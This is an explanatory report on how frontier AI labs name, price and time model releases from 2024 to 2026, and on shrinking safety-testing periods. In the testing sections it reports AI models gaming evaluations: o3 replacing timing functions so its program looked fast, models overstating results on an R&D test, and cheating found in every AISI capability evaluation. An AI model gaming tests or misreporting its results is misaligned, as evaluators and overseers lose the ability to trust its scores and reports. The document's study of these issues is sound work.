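  - Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026)
  - Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025)
    - Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (February 2026)
    - Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026)
      - Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (July 2026)
      - Gemini Robotics-ER 2 (July 2026)
      - Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026)
        - Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026)
          - Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026)

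In the tree, no later model descends from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google kept developing the Flash branch, and ten months after Gemini 3 Pro, its newest Flash model still descended from Gemini 3 Pro. The link for Flash Cyber comes from Constellation Research, and the rest come from Google DeepMind's model cards.

Gemini 4 Argon probably begins a new tree, because Google said it had started a new pre-training run for that generation. Reportedly, Carbon is based on Argon, and both Hydrogen and Neon are based on Carbon. As of 5 November, Google DeepMind's list of model cards included Argon but none of the three later models, so it can't be used to confirm these links.

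The dates are consistent with the reported tree but don't prove it. Google announced Carbon four weeks after Argon and at the same price, which would make sense if Carbon is Argon with further training, but Google could also have trained two models of similar size side by side. Hydrogen came out two days after Carbon's general release, and Neon eight days after it. If both are based on Carbon, Google must have made them from an internal version that existed before customers got Carbon.

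The number 4 also appears on models outside this tree. An early version of Gemini Nano 4, a model for Android phones, became available in April 2026, six months before Argon. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reports that Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4, whose parameters anyone can download. Google built Gemma 4 from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, according to its announcement, *Gemma 4*. Gemini Nano 4 is therefore more closely related to Gemini 3 than to Gemini 4.

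### Why Google keeps separate models for other media

Despite Google's early aim of a single model for all media, the main Gemini models still produce only text. Argon accepts text, images, video, audio and PDF files. Google has the Nano Banana line for images and Gemini Audio for speech. Its product pages also list Veo for video, Lyria for music, Genie for interactive worlds and Gemini Robotics.

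Speed is one likely reason. A voice assistant has to answer almost at once, so a model that thinks for four minutes first would be too slow. Google reports that Gemini 4 Live, released on 2 December, begins speaking after 0.39 seconds. It can also think for longer about difficult requests, and it keeps talking while it does.

Another reason is the amount of output. If a model produced video as discrete tokens, at 196 per frame and 24 frames a second, a 15-second clip would take 70,560 tokens, more than Argon's default limit of 65,536 for a whole answer. Real video generators compress their output heavily, and many do not predict tokens in order. Veo uses diffusion, which starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a clip. Adding diffusion to a model that mostly writes code would complicate its training and might not benefit its buyers.

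Robot models need extra training data. According to Google DeepMind (2026), Google trained Robotics-ER 2 on the datasets for Gemini 3.5 and added examples of reasoning about physical space and movement. Robotics-ER 2 has a context window of 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of the main model's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* describes the same approach for the previous version, which Google built on the Gemini 3.0 family. Google can therefore make a new robot model whenever the main family improves, without starting from scratch.

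Google Cloud describes Gemini Omni as a model that combines text, audio, images and video as input and produces video. A shop could give it a photograph of a coat and a clip of a person walking, and ask in writing for a video of that person wearing the coat. Users can then edit the video by describing the changes they want. Google opened the first version, Omni Flash, to developers in June 2026 and called it natively multimodal in *The latest AI news we announced in June 2026* (2026). By November, Omni 1.2 Flash could make 15-second videos at 30% lower cost, according to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026).

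Kilpatrick said in 2025 that he hoped to bring video generation into Gemini, and Omni partly does this. It has the Gemini name, but it is a separate model from Argon or Carbon, and Google still lists Veo beside it. Google's slogan for Omni is "Create anything from anything", but Google Cloud describes only video output.

Some separate models later become part of the main family. Google moved step-by-step reasoning from 2.0 Flash Thinking into Gemini 2.5, and in June 2026 it gave 3.5 Flash computer use, previously offered through a separate Gemini 2.5 model. Developing an ability separately lets a lab find out whether customers want it, and whether it harms other abilities, before adding it to the main model. Google has not published a rule for when it merges models, so it may not have planned this pattern.

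### OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6

In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4.5 would be the company's last model without a chain of thought. GPT-5 would follow within months and combine the GPT line with the "o" line of reasoning models. In April he changed the plan. OpenAI would release two more separate reasoning models before GPT-5, partly because combining everything had proved harder than expected and partly because he thought GPT-5 could be much better than originally planned.

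OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In ChatGPT, it was at first a set of models under one name. A program called a router sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model, so users no longer had to choose. This was the simpler product OpenAI had promised. OpenAI had also promised a single model, and said it intended to combine these abilities in one later.

OpenAI then raised the version number in small steps, with GPT-5.1 and 5.2 in late 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. GPT-5.6, released in July, came in three tiers named Luna, Terra and Sol, which Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* described as roughly "good", "better" and "best". By October, Sol was no longer the top tier, because OpenAI was also selling GPT-6 Astra at five times the price of GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, slightly less than the middle tier,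 GPT-5.6 Terra, had cost.

OpenAI also updates tiers separately, as with GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. The version numbers do not show which of these models share a base model.

### Anthropic's Claude 4 and Claude 5

Anthropic had long used three tiers, from the small Haiku through Sonnet to the large Opus. It began the Claude 4 generation in May 2025 with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 but no Haiku. In August it released Opus 4.1 and said substantially larger improvements would follow in the coming weeks. Sonnet 4.5 came 55 days later, then Haiku 4.5 in October and Opus 4.5 in November. The 4.5 improvements therefore reached the middle tier first and the largest last, the reverse of Google's order with Gemini 3.

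In 2026 Anthropic added a new tier, Fable, above Opus and numbered it separately from the other tiers. In October Fable 5.1 cost two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5, despite its lower number. By 9 November Willison was using Fable 5.2.

The three companies' prices were easier to compare than their names. This table uses the prices Willison gave in October and November, together with Constellation Research's price for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite:

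| Dollars per million tokens, input / output | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 / 50 | – | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 4 / 20 | Carbon and Argon from December | – | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 3 / 15 | Neon | – | – |
| 2 / 10 | Carbon and Argon until December | GPT-6 Sol and 6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| 1.50 / 7.50 | Hydrogen | – | – |
| 0.30 / 2.50 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | – | – |
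| 0.10 / 0.50 | – | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic charged exactly the same prices at three levels. Google priced most of its models between those levels and sold nothing at the top one. The equal prices suggest that the companies watch each other, though the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Argon's, but according to Willison, running a standard set of tests on Argon at full price would be only slightly cheaper than on Astra.

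### Which abilities came first

By the time GPT-5 and Claude 4 were released, the three families had gained many of the same abilities, but in different orders. The dates below are for each ability's first release, including prototypes and limited tests.

| Ability | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context window of 1 million tokens | April 2025 | February 2024 | August 2025 |
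| Memory across conversations | February 2024 | November 2024 | September 2025 |
| Training to reason step by step | September 2024 | December 2024 | February 2025 |
| Operating a computer or browser | January 2025 | December 2024 | October 2024 |

Google led on long context, OpenAI on memory and reasoning, and Anthropic on computer use. The other two labs took 9 to 19 months to follow on long context and memory, but 2 to 5 months on reasoning and computer use. Four abilities are too few to establish that labs now catch up faster, and the comparison counts a browser prototype, which is much less than a finished product.

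In each row, the labs that released later may not have copied the first. Google had named planning as a goal more than a year before OpenAI released o1, so it did not get that goal from OpenAI. But its first reasoning model, released three months after o1, relied on written reasoning like o1's instead of the search program Hassabis had in mind. Google may have developed this method in parallel or in response to OpenAI, and the release dates are compatible with both.

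## 2024 to 2026: shorter intervals between releases

A rival's launch can lead a lab to release a nearly finished model earlier or later than planned. It can also change which models the lab starts to build, though this takes months to have an effect. For three much-discussed clusters of launches, there is evidence beyond the launch dates in interviews, leaked memos, court filings and safety documents.

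### GPT-4o and Google's 2024 conference

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that Google's developer conference, where people expected more AI news, was the next day. Mann reports in *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI* that Google posted a video of its own voice assistant about 30 minutes before OpenAI's livestream. A company can easily change when it posts a short video, so the video is weak evidence about how labs time their model releases.

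The conference date was public well in advance, and OpenAI could have picked its own date to draw attention away from Google. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI and allege that Sam Altman moved the deadline up to compete with Google, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. According to PPC Land's account of their complaint, the new date was 13 May. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter died in 2025, made a similar allegation in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). These allegations are not court findings.

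According to OpenAI's system card, outside testers had early versions of GPT-4o from the beginning of March, about two months before the launch. Google's conference could therefore explain why the model came out that week, but not why it existed. OpenAI also launched the model before outside testing ended in late June. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and the safety team had to meet it. They may have chosen the date because of Google or for some other reason. An internal schedule with a later date, and a message explaining the change, would show which.

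### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.5 the same month. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) credits Google with starting this "flurry". On 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's sources in *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Goldman (2025) noted that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

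The memo changed what OpenAI's staff worked on. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Altman postponed advertising, an expanded shopping service and, to a lesser extent, agents. OpenAI needed the first two to reach its financial goals. The code red was to last eight weeks and end with a second big update in late January. OpenAI had reason to worry about its lead. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but the Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by Google's third-quarter results, and visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November.

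It is less clear that the code red changed the release date. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had worked on the model for many months. Because customers had been testing it for "several weeks", Kahn (2025) concluded in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI had finished it before the memo. OpenAI could still have finished it after Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. If "several weeks" meant three, testing began on 20 November.

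Other reports suggest that OpenAI hurried. The Verge reported, according to 9to5Mac, that OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.2 on 9 December, sooner than expected, as its first response to Gemini 3. Some employees apparently wanted more time to improve the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025). GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 97 days after GPT-5.

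Simo also told reporters not to see GPT-5.2 as a direct response to Gemini 3 Pro, which contradicts The Verge's report. If OpenAI had worked on the model for many months, Gemini 3 can't have been the reason it started. But Gemini 3 could still have led OpenAI to release a nearly finished model somewhat earlier, and competition could have already affected the release date before Altman sent his memo. Of the three cases, this one has the best evidence that a rival affected a launch, though it probably moved the date by a matter of weeks at most.

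Altman played down the episode. He told Kantrowitz, in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, that code reds were "relatively low stakes, somewhat frequent" and that Gemini 3 had so far had less impact than he had feared. He said OpenAI had also declared one over DeepSeek earlier that year. In the same interview, quoted by PC Gamer, he said he expected to declare one or two a year "for a long time".

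### Four labs in three days

On Tuesday 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The same day, OpenAI said it would soon release a model called Astra, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on Wednesday, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Thursday OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

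Altman told CNBC that all the labs were speeding up, and that the recent pace was partly because everyone had returned from summer holidays. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, said the timing was no coincidence. Noah Faro, who leads technology at the start-up Farsight, agreed. He said the labs rent large amounts of computing from the same few suppliers, so a shortage can reveal that a rival is preparing something, and that rumours travel fast in the industry. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised these interviews in *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). Abbasi and Faro show that the labs had a motive and a way to coordinate their timing, but neither gave an example of a lab changing a release date.

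The four companies' dates may well have different explanations. Google would probably have released Gemini 3.8 Flash at about that time anyway, because it was already updating Flash almost monthly, as Pichai had said in July that it would. OpenAI was coming out of what Latent Space's *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1* called a month of "self imposed pacing", which may have affected Astra's date more than any competitor did. The newsletter also described the days before Astra as a "familiar window to take the narrative". Anthropic had the best opportunity to use that window, because Fable 5.1 was an update and Astra was clearly on its way, but that doesn't prove Anthropic chose the date for that reason.

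### Counting the days between releases

An animated chart that spread widely on X on 22 September 2026 put the average interval between OpenAI and Anthropic model releases at 73 days in 2023 and 18 days in 2026. The Chinese outlet 新智元, which reported on the chart in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted eight major models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between 1 January and 22 September. That is 14 models in 265 days, or one every 18.9 days.

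The result depends on what counts as a model. OpenAI's total is six if each launch counts once: GPT-5.3 Codex in February, GPT-5.4 in March, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna together on 22 September. But Wondrasek (2026), in *The Model Release Treadmill*, counted five GPT-5 variants between 5 February and 5 May, a period that includes only three of these launches. Counts may differ on whether to include models such as GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a faster coding model that S&P Global (2026) described as specialised. Adding two variants for that period, two more for the three tiers of GPT-5.6, and one for counting Luna separately from Sol would bring OpenAI's total to 11, and the two companies' combined rate to one model every 13.9 days.

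A stricter count includes only models that set a new record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The five intervals between records from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 totaled 203 days, an average of 41 days each. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) also puts the average time a frontier model leads at 41 days.

Two other counts include more companies. Segreto's *The Release Clock* tracks the flagship models of seven labs, while Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* covers a wider range of releases. The table compares the four counts. Keenable's last figure comes from the 55 releases it lists between January and July 2026.

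| Count | Models included | Average interval in 2023 | Latest average interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 新智元 | Major models from OpenAI and Anthropic | 73 days | 18 days (2026) |
| Segreto | Flagships from seven labs | 38 days | 8 days (first half of 2026) |
| Keenable | A wider range of models | 17.4 days | 3.9 days (January to July 2026) |
| Epoch AI | Models that set a capability record | 352 days | 41 days (November 2025 to June 2026) |

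In each case the interval shrank to a quarter of its earlier length or less. The 2023 figure for Epoch AI is the least reliable number in the table because it is a single interval, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Still, the record has changed hands much more often since then. That would not have happened if labs had only split their progress into smaller, less important releases.

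Counting several labs' releases together gives a shorter interval than any one lab's. If n labs each release a model every T days, the combined interval is T / n. By 新智元's count, Anthropic released a model every 33 days and OpenAI every 44. Adding at least 28 models from ten Chinese developers reduces the combined interval to 6.3 days, without any lab releasing models faster. Averages also hide pauses. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described progress at the frontier as "sort of paused".

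The count allows a rough test of whether launches coincide by chance. OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day twice in this period: GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. If eight Anthropic launches and six OpenAI launches fell randomly across the period's 189 weekdays, the expected number of shared days would be 8 × 6 / 189, or about 0.25, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 40. If the labs launched only from Tuesday to Thursday, that chance would be about 1 in 15. Coincidence is therefore unlikely but possible, especially as people tend to run this kind of test only after noticing matching dates.

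Even if the release dates are connected, rivalry may not be the reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available on the same day in July 2026. According to Platformer, the only important question about a new model at that time was whether the Trump administration would allow anyone to use it. Two labs that depend on the same government's decisions can release models at the same time without responding to each other.

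### Why the intervals became shorter

Labs can release models more often partly because many are updates to existing ones. Faro described most models in the September week this way, with Astra the main exception. Frequent updates also make it easier to respond to a rival, because a lab that always has an improved version in testing can launch it a week or two early.

AI now also does some of the work of building AI. 新智元 attributes the faster pace to this, citing figures from Anthropic. The share of the company's AI research and development that Claude could lead by itself rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August. At OpenAI, agents were doing 3.1 times as many workdays as human researchers by mid-August, counting eight hours of an agent's work as a day.

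Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, suggested in June that even limited self-improvement should make labs release products and models more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else. *Plotting AI model release cadence* tested his claim by counting major releases since early 2023, and found that they were becoming more frequent at those two labs but not at Google, Meta or DeepSeek. That fits Mollick's explanation, but Anthropic and OpenAI also had other reasons to release faster. Google has since sped up too, with monthly Flash updates and four Gemini 4 models in one autumn.

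Anthropic's figures seem hard to reconcile with the test results in Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method.

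Both findings can be true. Much of the work in an AI lab is preparing data, running experiments and fixing software, and a model that leads a quarter of all projects may be leading the more routine ones. That would help a lab release updates quickly but would do less to help it invent new methods. But the measure is Anthropic's own and may not reflect the time saved on a release. It also can't explain why Segreto's average interval fell from 29 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, before Claude could lead even 1% of the research, though AI coding tools may already have saved engineers time.

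Customers who change models quickly give labs another reason to release often. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported that companies' IT teams were avoiding long commitments so they could switch providers. Tunguz estimates that models keep just under 10% to about 40% of customers over the first months, compared with about 90% for ordinary business software.

Vercel, which hosts websites and sells developers access to many AI models, reported in November 2026 that models had a half-life of six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models*). If a model's traffic did halve every six weeks, only about 5% would remain after half a year. But Vercel has an interest in showing that developers switch often, and its customers may move faster than a bank or a hospital would. The figures also don't distinguish between customers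 who leave a lab and those who move to its next model. Some customers have to switch because a lab retires the model they use. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for 14 October, less than six months later.

Many customers choose cheaper models over the best one. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, 84% of tokens go to models that are not state of the art, according to another post by Tunguz (2026). The six most popular of these models offer about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of Claude Fable 5's price. In August, *Nobody Wants Anthropic’s Best AI Model Anymore* (Landymore, 2026) reported that spending on Anthropic's flagship was levelling off because cheaper models were good enough.

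The releases of 22 September fit this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower development at the frontier earlier that month, and neither launch was a major step up in capabilities. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 and cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5, while OpenAI presented GPT-6 Sol and Luna as versions of Astra for everyday work. In *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said the two labs were in a price war. Price competition also shortens the average interval between releases, because a flagship and a later, cheaper version of it count as two releases.

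OpenAI and Anthropic also had to impress investors. The June 2026 newsletter *Claude Fable 5, or Mythos for the masses* mentioned OpenAI's preliminary paperwork for a public offering. By September, private investors valued each company at almost $1 trillion. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November at $83 each and was worth more than $1.27 trillion at the end of the first day, according to *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, an article in the Chinese outlet 钛媒体. The article argues that releases have become a performance target in themselves.

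There is little evidence that a stock market listing determined any particular launch date, although a company preparing to sell shares benefits from regular good news. Alphabet and Meta were public companies throughout this period, and until mid-2026 they released major models less often than Anthropic and OpenAI. The intervals also began to shrink long before Anthropic or OpenAI was close to listing. Updates to existing models explain more of the change, because they account for both how labs could release so often and why they might want to.

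### Model fatigue

Zhen Lu, chief executive of the AI company Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem, although he was excited about the new models. Companies have to compare the price and abilities of each model, and testing takes computing power that they could use for their own products. Suresh Vasudevan, who runs the start-up Clockwork Systems, said that if his company wanted to evaluate ten models for a task, it might test only five.

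Switching also takes work after a company has chosen a model. 新智元 gives the example of a developer who moved an application to Claude Opus 5 in late July and then to Opus 5.5 two months later. Requests that tried to turn off the model's thinking would fail with an error on Opus 5.5. Unless the developer had set the effort level, it would also drop from high to medium, changing both the cost and the quality of answers. Instructions that had helped an older model could make a newer one perform worse. For example, Opus 5 already checked its own work, so a reminder to do so made it check too much.

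Revising instructions for a new model can save money. In a demonstration by Anthropic's Lance Martin, a system for handling support tickets cost 2.45 cents per ticket with Opus 4.8. Switching to Opus 5.5 with the same instructions reduced this to 2.02 cents, and revising the instructions with Anthropic's tool reduced it to 1.83 cents. At a million tickets a year, the revision would save $1,900, which might not cover the developer's time if the next model arrives two months later and needs new instructions.

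## 2023 to 2026: less time for safety testing

Unlike customers, who can skip a new model if they have no time to test it, safety testers have to examine it before its public release, and the lab decides when that is. Testers probably have less time than they had for GPT-4. Since 2024, several news reports have described testing periods shrinking from months to days, but the best-known figures measure different things and exaggerate the change.

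### From six months to a few days

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before announcing it in March 2023. Testers found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months, according to people quoted in TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

GPT-4o had a tighter schedule. In July 2024 The Washington Post, citing unnamed OpenAI staff, reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week before the May launch. One of them said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. Outside testers had had early versions since March, so the one-week rush came at the end of a longer testing period.

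In February 2025, METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before its release. On 11 April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate new models. The newspaper cited eight unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week for o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released on 16 April, and a person testing it called the reduction in testing time "reckless".

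| Model | Time before release | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About six months | The whole testing programme |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | About ten weeks | Outside testers, starting with early versions |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | About a week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | One week | METR, with an early checkpoint |
| o3 (April 2025) | Three weeks | METR |
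| o3 (April 2025) | Less than a week | Some of the Financial Times' sources |

The first and last rows are not directly comparable, because the first covers a whole testing programme and the last covers only the time some testers had within one. METR's evaluation of o3 lasted three weeks, according to The Decoder, so METR had more time for o3 than for GPT-4.5. METR still called the period relatively short. It had used only simple harnesses and expected that more effort would produce higher scores, as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Some readers took METR's comment about time to mean that it had less time for o3 than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. METR had not meant that, according to a correction reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

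OpenAI defended its shorter schedule by pointing to automated tests, which need less of people's time. Critics objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of finished models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that a former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

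OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* is consistent with both accounts. OpenAI tested the models for dangerous capabilities throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then ran a final automated round on the versions it was about to launch. Automation works well for dangers that already have a test but is less useful for finding new ones, which may be what took testers two months with GPT-4.

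Another complaint concerned fine-tuning, which is extra training on specialised data. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models to find out how dangerous someone determined to misuse them could make them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. For o3, OpenAI did train a "helpful-only" version that answers harmful requests instead of refusing. Testing that version shows what o3 can already do, but not what it could do after extra training in biology.

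The gap mattered because o3 was close to OpenAI's "High" risk level. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach that level, but several of its biology tests suggested that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI also described its results as a lower bound on what the models could do, so they gave only weak reassurance that o3 was below the threshold. More time to draw out the model's abilities would have made that reassurance stronger.

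Time also limits how many attempts testers can run and read, which matters for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a share p of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

METR caught o3 cheating in about 1–2% of its attempts. In one attempt, the model replaced the functions that timed its program so that the program appeared to run very fast. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of attempts, testers have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 attempts, and they need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. If it occurs once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 for the same 95% chance.

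The Financial Times' sources blamed competition for the rushed testing. The Decoder names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with, and TechBriefly adds the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Staff and testers knew how many days they had, but may have known less about why the time was short. OpenAI has not published an earlier test plan that would show whether it had originally planned more time.

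### Google's missing model card

Labs can also save time before a launch by postponing the report on their tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes several promises that Google appeared to break when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in March 2025. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report was to include tests for dangerous capabilities, the model's important limitations and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

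The White House pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google advertised as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Google published the model card two weeks later.

Google's other explanation, that the release was experimental, is not very convincing. The promise was about public releases, and within days anyone could use 2.5 Pro for free in the Gemini app. Calling a model experimental warns users that it may be unreliable, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who could misuse it. If Google had completed its tests, as the spokesperson said, it could at least have published a summary.

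In Seoul, Google had also promised to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in its risk assessments. When Fortune asked whether the British or American government institute had evaluated 2.5 Pro, the spokesperson didn't say. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. Nolan and Kahn note that OpenAI similarly published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after first releasing it. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told them that nobody would release a car or a plane first and look into its safety later.

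Google has since published its safety documents more promptly. The card for Gemini 3 Pro was online on launch day in November 2025, and Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is dated October 2026, the month of Argon's general release. In early November, when only selected users had Gemini 4 Carbon, Google had not listed a card for it. Google now seems to treat general release as the deadline for publishing a card. That is easier to defend when the early users are a small group of cyber defenders than it was with 2.5 Pro. Readers still can't tell from a card's publication date how much time the testers had.

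### Safety rules that depend on rivals

o3 was the first model OpenAI released under the version of its safety framework from April 2025. That version has a clause for the case in which another lab releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on four conditions. It must confirm that the rival really has released such a system, judge that its own change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

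The clause applies to safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and doesn't mention the length of tests. It could still lead to an earlier release, because building and checking safeguards takes time.

The case for the clause is that strict safeguards may achieve little once an unguarded alternative exists. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and a rival's unguarded model can help them as well as OpenAI's can. If OpenAI refuses, all 100 can go to the rival, so OpenAI's filters prevent no attacks but still turn away some security researchers by mistake. Those researchers may take their business to the less careful company too.

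This argument depends on the two models being equally capable. If ten of the 100 attackers could succeed only with OpenAI's model, loosening its safeguards would help those ten. OpenAI would have to estimate that number itself, and it would have a commercial reason to estimate low.

The effects can also build up across companies. Suppose three labs block 95% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases a model that blocks 40%. Each of the three could drop to 50%, still above the fourth, and argue, perhaps correctly, that this added little risk because attackers already had the fourth lab's model. If the fourth lab later improved its model to block 95%, the other three would have the weaker safeguards, and OpenAI's four conditions do not require OpenAI to return to its old standard. The duty to announce any change is the best protection against this, since it gives outsiders a chance to object.

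Under its 2026 framework, Google DeepMind considers rivals' models as one factor in its general judgement of misuse risk, not as a special exception. This is more flexible than OpenAI's clause, and outsiders may find it harder to tell when rivals' models have affected a decision.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the most. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities, although a footnote allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had already passed the same threshold without them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it considered itself the leading developer and thought the risk of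 catastrophe was significant. A delay would therefore depend on how far competitors had progressed, whether or not they had released anything dangerous.

### What outside testers can manage

Testers remained short of time and access after o3. In July 2026, some told Axios that they had far less time than before to study models, sometimes days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several testers often had to share one connection to a model, with a usage cap.

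A cap on tokens per minute can prevent testers from finishing a test in the time they have. METR's suite from early 2026 had 228 tasks with six attempts at each, or 1,368 runs. If each run used 2 million tokens, the whole test would need about 2.7 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of 1 million tokens a minute, that would take just under two days. If four testers shared the limit equally, the test would take each of them more than a week, and a tester with only five days would have to drop tasks or attempts.

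Tests of dangerous skills are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. Canal would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments for this information.

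Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the testers' dependence on the labs. Companies give access voluntarily, he told Axios, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." A tester who complains too loudly about a short deadline may not get the next model. Public complaints could therefore be an unreliable guide to how common short deadlines are.

Longer access would give testers more time to check suspicious results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it has found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to a hard task's answer can get a high automated score without having the ability being tested, so testers have to examine what the model did before trusting the score.

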